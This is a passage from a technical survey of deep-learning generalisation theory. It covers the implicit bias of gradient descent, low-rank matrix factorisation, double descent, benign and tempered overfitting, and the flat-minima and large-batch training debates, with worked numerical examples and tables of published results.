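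Their main theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Let $q_i$ be the margin on example $i$ and let the training loss be the sum of $e^{-q_i}$. Once this sum falls below 1, every term is below 1, so every margin is positive and the network classifies all the training examples correctly. From then on, the quantity

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{-\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-q_i(\theta)}\right)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^K}$$

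never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. It differs from the normalised margin by at most $\ln n/\lVert\theta\rVert^K$, which shrinks to zero as the weights grow. Similar results hold for the logistic and cross-entropy losses.

Gradient descent need not reach the largest possible margin. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach directions that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any margin-maximising solution must meet. For linear models, these conditions guarantee the maximum margin. In a deep network, solutions with smaller margins can also meet them, and Lyu and Li say that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent ends at one.

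They trained convolutional networks on MNIST to see how quickly the margin grows. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the final margin to about 0.0012. The training loss was then below $10^{-800}$, far smaller than any positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. Longer training also noticeably increased the distance from images to the boundary between classes, so small changes to an image were less likely to alter its predicted label.

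This theorem covers ReLU networks much like those in use, except that it requires infinitely small steps and excludes bias terms. In the experiments, the margin also grew in networks with bias terms. The theorem's version for ordinary gradient descent applies only to smooth networks, which rules out ReLUs. Both versions apply only once the network fits its training set, so they do not determine which of the many KKT solutions earlier training leads towards.

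### Matrix factorisation and low rank

The way a model combines its weights can also change which fit gradient descent finds. In the earlier example with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$, training the coefficients directly gave $(1,2)$. If the coefficients are instead written as squares, $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$, and gradient flow trains $u_1$ and $u_2$, each coefficient grows in proportion to its current size. The proportional growth rate of $w_2$ is twice that of $w_1$ because its input is twice as large. If both coefficients start at 0.0001, they end near $(0.016,2.49)$. As the starting values shrink towards zero, the result approaches $(0,2.5)$, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

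Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, proved this for any number of coefficients, provided training reaches an exact fit. They mainly studied matrices. Matrix completion is the task of filling in a table, such as film ratings by different viewers, from a few of its entries. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set.

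This is possible only if the table has some structure, usually assumed to be low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few patterns. A matrix's singular values are the strengths of its independent patterns. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum.

Gunasekar and colleagues wrote the unknown matrix as a product $UU^\top$ and trained $U$ by gradient descent. This model is a two-layer network with no nonlinearity. They made $U$ large enough for $UU^\top$ to have any rank, so the model itself did not restrict the solution to low rank.

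"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (2017) reports an attempt to reconstruct a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent with a small learning rate and a start close to zero still reconstructed the matrix well, and its solution had a nuclear norm close to the minimum. The paper conjectures that with infinitely small steps and a start infinitely close to zero, gradient descent converges exactly to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

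They proved the conjecture only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order. Then the directions of the patterns stay fixed and only their strengths change, much as in the example with squares. The matrices that pick out single entries in matrix completion generally do not commute.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture that gradient descent prefers the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They used products of two, three and four matrices to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With many known entries, every depth recovered the true matrix, which was also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With few known entries, gradient descent found solutions with a larger nuclear norm than that fit but a lower effective rank, a measure that counts a weak pattern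 as only a fraction of a full one. This effect was stronger for deeper products, which also predicted the missing entries better.

They explained the effect of depth with an equation for the singular values. If $W$ is the product of $N$ matrices, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\sigma_r$ is a singular value with associated directions $u_r$ and $v_r$, then under gradient flow

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=-N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(W),\,u_rv_r^\top\big\rangle$$

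The last factor measures how much the loss would change if the pattern became stronger. The factor $\sigma_r^{2-2/N}$ makes large singular values grow faster than small ones. If two patterns have singular values 1 and 0.01 and strengthening either would reduce the loss equally, both grow at the same rate without factorisation ($N=1$). With two matrices, the stronger pattern grows 100 times as fast, and with three, about 460 times as fast. Training therefore tends to fit the data with a few strong patterns before the weak ones have grown. The equation assumes that the matrices start out balanced, which holds approximately when they all start near zero.

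*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) disproved the conjecture about the nuclear norm with a 4 × 4 matrix that has six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to a rank-1 fit that has a nuclear norm of 20,002 and fills some of the missing entries with 10,000.

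### An example in which every norm grows

That counterexample rules out only the nuclear norm. Some months earlier, Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, had ruled out all norms at once with a 2 × 2 matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Any value $z$ of the missing entry fits the known entries exactly. All the common norms, including the nuclear norm, are smallest at $z=0$, and every norm tends to infinity as $|z|$ does. The determinant is $z\cdot 0-1\cdot 1=-1$, so every exact fit has rank 2. But as $|z|$ grows, one singular value grows with it and the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix approaches rank 1. Minimising a common norm therefore favours $z=0$, while approaching rank 1 requires $|z|$ to grow without bound.

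Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices never changes the sign of the product's determinant. Suppose a 2×2 product starts with a positive determinant, and training fits its off-diagonal entries to 1 and one diagonal entry, $c$, to 0, while the loss doesn't depend on the other diagonal entry, $z$. The determinant stays positive only if $zc$ exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries, which is about 1. If $c$ has fallen to 0.01, $z$ must be above about 100. As the loss approaches zero, $z$ therefore grows without limit, and all norms of the matrix go to infinity while its effective rank falls towards 1.

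With the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half. The proof assumes balanced starting matrices and infinitely small steps, but experiments with ordinary gradient descent showed the same growth in the norm. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only products of two matrices with a particular start. The infinite norm depends on the known entry being exactly zero. If it is a small number $\varepsilon$ instead, the norm stays finite, though it can still be far above the minimum.

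This example is extreme because gradient descent cannot reach any exact fit from a positive starting determinant, but it still shows that no single norm describes what gradient descent on factorised matrices minimises. Razin and Cohen suggest rank as a better description. They found a similar tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), whose factorisation corresponds to a certain type of nonlinear network.

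### The penalty that finite steps add

Several of these theorems assume infinitely small steps, but real training uses finite ones. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the difference that this makes. Let $E$ be the loss, $h$ the learning rate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $E$. Gradient flow follows a curved path, and after time $h$ it has moved from $\theta$ to approximately

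$$\theta-h\nabla E+\frac{h^2}{2}H\nabla E$$

A gradient descent step goes straight to $\theta-h\nabla E$, so it differs from the flow by $-\frac{h^2}{2}H\nabla E$. Because $H\nabla E$ is half the gradient of $\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2$, gradient flow on a slightly different loss makes up for this difference:

$$\tilde E(\theta)=E(\theta)+\frac{h}{4}\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients. For example, with $E=\theta^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step from $\theta=1$ leads to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on $E$ and 0.9003 on $\tilde E$, the loss with the penalty. The one-step error shrinks like $h^3$ for $\tilde E$ and $h^2$ for $E$, where $h$ is the learning rate.

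The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not rule out any exact fit, but it can change which one training reaches by changing the path. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts $abx$ from an input $x$, using two weights, $a$ and $b$. Larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller $a^2+b^2$. However, every exact fit to their single training example has the same product $ab$, so all of them make identical predictions. The example shows that the learning rate affects which weights training finds, but not that it affects generalisation.

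Their evidence on generalisation comes from networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where larger learning rates were associated with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. Because a larger learning rate might improve accuracy for other reasons, they also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with the gradient penalty added to the loss. Its test accuracy rose, which supports the view that the penalty itself improves generalisation. However, their main comparisons used each network at the training step where its test accuracy was highest, so the results are weaker evidence about networks trained until they fit the data exactly.

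Barrett and Dherin's theorem assumes a smooth loss, moderate learning rates and gradients from the whole training set. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the calculation to SGD and reports that the penalty can raise test accuracy. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the penalty as a test case for measuring implicit regularisation, because its exact size is known from theory, but does not aim to retest the claims about generalisation.

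### How close the theorems come to real networks

The table lists the conditions under which each result holds.

| Result | Model | Steps | Solution or tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Linear, squared loss, zero start | Any size that converges | Exact fit with the smallest weights |
| Soudry and colleagues | Linear, separable data | Small and fixed | Maximum margin |
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous networks that already fit the data | Infinitely small for ReLUs | KKT point of the margin problem |
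| Gunasekar and colleagues | Two-layer linear, commuting measurements, start near zero | Infinitely small | Smallest nuclear norm |
| Arora and colleagues | Deep linear, balanced start | Infinitely small | Faster growth of large singular values |
| Barrett and Dherin | Any smooth loss | Moderate, whole training set | Paths with smaller gradients |

Only the results of Lyu and Li and of Barrett and Dherin apply to deep nonlinear networks in which all layers are trained, and neither bounds test error. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer, across a wide range of learning rates and compared their weight norm, sharpness and test error. The network with the lowest test error never had the smallest weight norm, partly because large learning rates reduce the sharpness of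 the solution while increasing its norm.

A preference for small weights also does not explain the differences between architectures. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network and a slightly larger fully connected one on CIFAR-10, using SGD and no explicit regularisation. The generalisation gap was 14 points for the Inception network and 48 for the fully connected one. If training favours small weights in both, the difference must come from which functions each architecture can produce with small weights. Soudry and colleagues noted that, apart from special cases such as deep linear networks, it was not yet clear how to translate a preference among weights into a preference among functions.

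## 2018 to 2026: how a model can fit noise exactly and still predict well

A model that fits noisy training data exactly also fits the noise. According to the U-shaped curve in statistics textbooks, such a model is too large and should predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error as they increased model size. It fell, rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold (the smallest size at which the model fits every training example), then fell again as the model kept growing. They called this pattern double descent.

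### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a model with $N$ fixed random features, each a wave of random direction and frequency, where training chooses only the weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST digits and took the minimum-norm solution when several exact fits existed. At $N=10{,}000$, the model fitted the digits exactly but had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell below the lowest point of the first U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

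They attributed the second descent to the size of the weights. At the threshold there is essentially one exact fit, and it needs huge weights because it must match the labels using features that have little to do with them. Extra features allow more exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm has smaller weights than the fit at the threshold. When they fitted 10 points on a line with 40 random ReLU features, the norm of the weights was about 695 (after scaling for the number of features). With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

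*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) disputes the suggestion that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern, and cites related work from 1989 onwards.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 images of digits. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples multiplied by the 10 outputs. By this rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet. But Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters, so the rule does not give the threshold for deep networks.

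Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced the parameter count with a measure that depends on training. The effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

"Deep Double Descent" (2019) defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$, and uses $\varepsilon=0.1$. The paper hypothesises that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of training examples $n$, and may raise test error when the two are close. It could not specify how close, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

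"Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) reports experiments on versions of ResNet18, a residual network, of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with wrong labels on 15% of the training images. Test error peaked at the width that could only just fit the training set. Test error also varied during training. In a large network, it fell, rose as the network came to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that barely reached zero training error, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best.

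Finally, they changed the number of training examples. Fitting a larger training set requires a larger model, so the peak moves towards larger models. For some transformers trained to translate German into English, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences increased the test loss.

Label noise made every form of double descent stronger. The table gives some of the settings that Nakkiran and colleagues tried.

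| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| German–English translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

"Deep Double Descent" argues that label noise matters because it makes the labels harder for the model to represent, and that difficult clean data can have the same effect. This would explain the peak in test error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and only 500 training images in each.

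Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the double descent peak, although Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be why double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models and vision transformers.

### A linear model with numbers

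Double descent describes the test loss, and the generalisation gap follows a different curve. Below the threshold, the training loss falls as the model grows, so the gap can widen even while the test loss falls. Above the threshold, the training loss is close to zero, so the gap is approximately equal to the test loss.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the curve for linear regression, where it can be followed exactly. Suppose that there are $n$ examples and $p$ independent features of variance 1, and that the label is a linear function of the features plus noise. Let the true weights have squared length 1 and the noise have variance 0.25. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit. When $n$ and $p$ are large and $g=p/n$, the excess risk (the test loss minus the unavoidable 0.25) is

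$$\text{excess risk}=\begin{cases}0.25\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex]\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\dfrac{0.25}{g-1} & g>1\end{cases}$$

The term $1-1/g$ is bias, which comes from the part of the true weights outside the span of the training inputs. The terms with 0.25 are variance, the error from fitting noise. They grow sharply near $g=1$ because the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, and fitting noise along those directions takes very large weights.

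| Parameters per example, $g$ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.025 | 2.50 | 2.475 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The excess risk does fall a second time, but only to 0.75, at $g=2$, which is three times the excess risk of the smaller model at $g=0.5$. As $g$ increases further, the risk rises towards 1, the value for a model that always predicts zero.

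The expected squared length of the weights keeps falling as $g$ grows, from 3.4 at $g=1.1$ to 0.75 at $g=2$ and 0.13 at $g=10$, where the model is almost useless. Small weights are therefore a sign that the noise does little harm, but they can also mean that the fit has lost most of the signal. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that calling an individual model simple does not establish that it will generalise.

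Overparameterised models do better when each added feature captures part of the signal that the model previously missed, a case Hastie and colleagues analyse. If the missing share of the signal is $1/(1+g)$, their formula gives a lowest excess risk of about 0.94 in the example, near $g=6$. This is lower than the risk of every smaller model, but barely better than predicting zero.

The gain is much larger in their latent-space model, where the label depends on a few hidden variables and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so test error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest for the largest models.

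A penalty on the weights removes the peak. Hastie and colleagues proved that with equally strong features, the best penalty always predicts better than the exact fit. In the example, the best penalty lowers the excess risk from infinity to 0.39 at $g=1$ and from 0.75 to 0.64 at $g=2$. In the latent-space model with very many features, however, the best penalty is zero.

A large model's size can also be easier to choose. Lavie and colleagues fitted polynomials to noisy data and found that the number of terms strongly affected test error below the threshold but hardly affected it far above. For a costly model that a company can train only once, this tolerance for an imperfect choice of size may matter more than the lowest possible error.

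### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), objected to the horizontal axis of these curves. They re-examined the examples of double descent in methods other than deep networks and found that each parameter count combined two different ways of growing a model. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, Belkin and colleagues had first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data and then added more trees. Larger trees fit the data more closely, whereas averaging more trees smooths the prediction. The second descent began when they switched from enlarging the tree to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by switching at a different point.

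In linear regression the switch happens at $p=n$. Below that, each added feature gives the model another direction to fit. Above it, the minimum-norm solution always uses $n$ directions, and adding features only changes which ones.

They therefore replaced the raw count. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat y(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. The effective number of parameters is

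$$p_{\text{eff}}=n\cdot\operatorname{average}_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)^2$$

where the average runs over test inputs. A $k$-nearest-neighbour average gives weight $1/k$ to each of $k$ labels, so it has $n/k$ effective parameters. Plotted against this measure, the curves folded back into the traditional U.

The linear example shows how the folding works. The sum of squared weights there equals the variance divided by 0.25. The model with $g=10$ has ten real parameters per example but only 0.11 effective ones, whereas the model with $g=1.1$ has 10. Writing $e$ for the effective parameters per example, the excess risk for $g>1$ becomes

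$$\frac{1}{1+e}+0.25\,e$$

This is a U with its lowest point, 0.75, at $e=1$. The largest models sit at its left end, where they underfit.

The objection shows that these methods still follow the classical trade-off when complexity is measured by how strongly predictions react to the training labels. But a model's size alone does not determine $p_{\text{eff}}$, which depends on the fitted model and the test inputs. It therefore describes the second descent but does not predict which large models will generalise.

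The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Wilson reports that a related quantity, effective dimensionality, falls along with test error during the second descent of a residual network. Effective dimensionality counts the directions in weight space that the training data determine.

### When fitting noise is benign

The linear example predicts poorly because its features are all equally strong. They spread the noise thinly over many directions, but they spread the signal just as thinly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows that a better set of features has a few strong directions that carry the signal and a very large number of weak ones that absorb the noise.

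Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions that remain after removing the first $k$, they defined two effective ranks:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If $N$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $N$. If a few dominate, both are small. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the excess risk from fitting the noise is then, up to constant factors,

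$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise using the weak directions. Overfitting is benign if both terms vanish as $n$ grows and $r_0/n$ also vanishes, so that the fit keeps the signal.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance 0.00001. Then $k^*=10$ and $R_{10}$ is a million, so the noise adds about $0.01\sigma^2+0.001\sigma^2$ to the prediction error. The second term comes from the million weak directions. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, so a small weight along it is enough to fit that example's noise. The weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with a dot product of about 0.01. Each training example's noise therefore changes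 a new prediction by about a thousandth of the noise's size, and the 1,000 independent contributions have a total variance of about $1{,}000\times0.001^2\sigma^2=0.001\sigma^2$.

Equal-strength features fail this test for a different reason. With $g=10$, the noise term is only about $0.1\sigma^2$, but $r_0/n$ is 10, so the model loses the signal.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

The conditions for benign overfitting are strict. If the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, then $r_k$ is roughly $k/(\alpha-1)$. It reaches a multiple of $n$ only when $k$ is proportional to $n$, so $k^*/n$ does not tend to zero as $n$ grows.

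Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classified methods that fit noisy data exactly by what happens to their test loss as the training set grows:

- **Benign:** it approaches the lowest possible value.
- **Tempered:** it settles at a worse but still useful value.
- **Catastrophic:** it grows without limit, or the predictions become no better than guessing.

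Copying the label of the nearest training example leads to tempered overfitting. If 20% of labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random and the true classes are otherwise clear, the error rate on new labels approaches 32% as the training set grows, compared with the lowest possible rate of 20%.

For kernel regression, they calculated that a power-law spectrum with exponent $\alpha$ leads to a test loss of $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With $\alpha=1.5$, fitting the noise permanently adds $0.5\sigma^2$ to the test loss. Kernels corresponding to very wide ReLU networks have power-law spectra and are tempered, while the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic in a fixed number of dimensions. Lavie and colleagues also classify the peak of double descent as catastrophic.

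In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments, deep networks were tempered when trained until they fitted noisy labels and benign when stopped early. The first result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' runs on partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. Benign overfitting therefore describes some linear models well but only approximates the behaviour of real networks. The approximation is close when the labels are nearly clean, because there is little noise to fit.

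### Networks that learn their features

These theorems assume fixed features. They extend to extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. In such a network the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another, stays constant, and the network behaves like a linear model. Ordinary networks change their features as they learn.

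Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to extend the separation of signal and noise to networks whose kernel changes. At each moment, the errors on the training examples determine how the weights move, which changes the predictions on both training and test inputs. Some patterns of error across the training examples do not move the weights at any point in training. Litman and Guo call the space of these patterns the reservoir and everything else the signal channel. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, even if the kernel changes a great deal.

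That result is sound, but it explains less than Litman and Guo claim. Errors in the reservoir never move the weights, so under squared loss they never shrink. A network that has fitted every training label exactly has no errors in the reservoir, and any noise it has fitted went through the signal channel. The reservoir therefore accounts for noise that training leaves unfitted, although they describe benign overfitting as noise that sits in the reservoir when the fit is exact.

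Their account of fitted noise relies on how SGD accumulates small steps. If training lasts for a time $T$ (the learning rate $\eta$ times the number of steps) with batches of $b$ examples, a genuine pattern moves the test predictions by an amount proportional to $T$. Noise moves them by at most the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}}$$

With 50,000 examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.004, so noise should accumulate far more slowly than signal. However, the theorem assumes a form of stability in which replacing any two training examples changes the relevant gradients by only about $1/n$. This assumption is doubtful in the most important case, when a network has memorised wrong labels. The network's gradient on a mislabelled example is small because it trained on that example, and would be large otherwise.

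A further theorem states that, under squared loss, the changes in test predictions are an exact linear function of the changes in training predictions. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the changes calculated from this relation had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes and a relative error of 0.165. But the linear function depends on the training run, and the theorem also covers runs on random labels, where the changes in test predictions are useless, so it does not distinguish networks that generalise from those that do not.

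Litman and Guo derive benign overfitting and double descent explicitly only for a fixed kernel. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error from an exact fit is then

$$\sigma^2\sum_j\frac{\lVert J_Q v_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly the training outputs respond to a change of the weights in direction $v_j$, and $\lVert J_Qv_j\rVert$ does the same for the test outputs. Noise is harmless if the test outputs hardly respond in the directions where the training outputs respond weakly. This is the mechanism of the linear theorems again. The formula guarantees a finite error, and keeping it small still takes a condition like the one on effective ranks.

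They also used the theory to modify the Adam optimiser so that it updates a weight only when the average gradient over a batch is large compared with the variation between examples' gradients. On a small transformer learning division modulo 97, the modified optimiser reached 95% accuracy on unseen cases after 5,950 steps, against 29,450 for a standard version of Adam. When they fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of answers ranked by preference, with 30% of the pairs reversed, the modified optimiser raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641. Filtering out noise would help little if ordinary training already made fitted noise harmless, so these improvements fit the tempered description of real networks better than the benign one.

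## 2016 to 2026: whether flat minima explain a small gap

Another explanation is based on how the training loss changes near the final weights, rather than on norms, margins or effective ranks. Training normally ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the training loss. The loss rises steeply around some minima and barely rises around others, which are called flat. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that networks at flat minima do better on new data.

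### Fewer bits for a flat region

The argument starts from the minimum description length principle. Hinton and van Camp (1993) state in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that the best model of some data minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe its errors. A more complex model can fit the training data better, but it takes more bits to describe.

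Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, connected this principle to the shape of the loss. If all the weights can move at once, each by up to its own amount $\Delta_i$, without pushing the training error above a tolerable level, nobody needs to record them more precisely than that. The number of bits for $W$ weights is then

$$B=-\sum_{i=1}^{W}\log_2\Delta_i$$

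A weight that tolerates changes of 1/4 takes 2 bits to specify, and one that tolerates only 1/1,024 takes 10. Their training method minimised the training error plus a multiple of $B$. They tested it on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. In ten paired runs, ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, while networks trained with the new method were 0 to 0.25 points above it. *Flat Minima* (1997), which gives a fuller version of the argument, concludes that flat minima correspond to simple networks and low expected overfitting.

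The saving in bits is too small to give a useful guarantee by itself. Even at 2 bits per weight, the union bound for Zhang and colleagues' Inception network on CIFAR-10 would be 4.8, which is still vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds use flatness more effectively.

### Two measures of sharpness

Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $L$ at a minimum $\theta$. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and many researchers call this number the sharpness. A second definition takes the worst rise in loss within a radius $\varepsilon$. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for a small radius the two definitions are closely related:

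$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2$$

With a radius of 0.1, the loss rises by at most about 0.005 if the largest curvature is 1, and by about 0.5 if it is 100.

### Large batches

Training on large batches lets many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that it tends to produce worse networks. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) compared batches of 256 examples with batches of 10% of the training set on six networks, training each from five random starts until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the differences in test accuracy were almost entirely differences in the generalisation gap.

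Their sharpness score is the largest rise in loss found within a small box around the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum and multiplied by 100.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
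| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

For every network, the large batch led to a sharper minimum and lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues attribute this to the noise in small batches, which pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones. Around the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the space.

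However, a larger rise in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Sharpness rose about 170-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, but only about ninefold for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Data augmentation and two changes to the training method narrowed the difference in accuracy, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that large-batch training generalises worse because it takes fewer steps. With the same number of epochs, a batch of 4,096 takes 32 times fewer steps than a batch of 128. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run with few steps explores less of the weight space. They made three changes to large-batch training. They multiplied the learning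 rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which keeps the noise in each step about the same size. They computed batch-normalisation statistics over small groups of examples inside the large batch. They also lengthened the schedule until the number of steps matched the small-batch run.

| Network | Data | Small batch (%) | Large batch (%) | Large batch, new learning rate and normalisation (%) | The same, with equal steps (%) |
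|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.27 | 97.05 | 97.60 | 98.53 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.10 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.50 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet16-4 | CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

With the same number of training steps, large batches matched or beat small ones on five networks and came within 0.13 points on the sixth. Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that long training at the initial high learning rate helps even while the training and validation errors show no visible change. The benefit appears when the learning rate drops.

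Matching the number of steps removes the accuracy loss but uses 32 times as many epochs. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate proportional to the batch size and raised gradually at the start. Large batches therefore need not generalise badly, but this does not settle whether flatness matters. Hoffer and colleagues assume that it does when they argue that reaching a wide minimum takes many steps, but their experiments compare accuracy and distance travelled, not sharpness.

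### Multiplying one layer by 10

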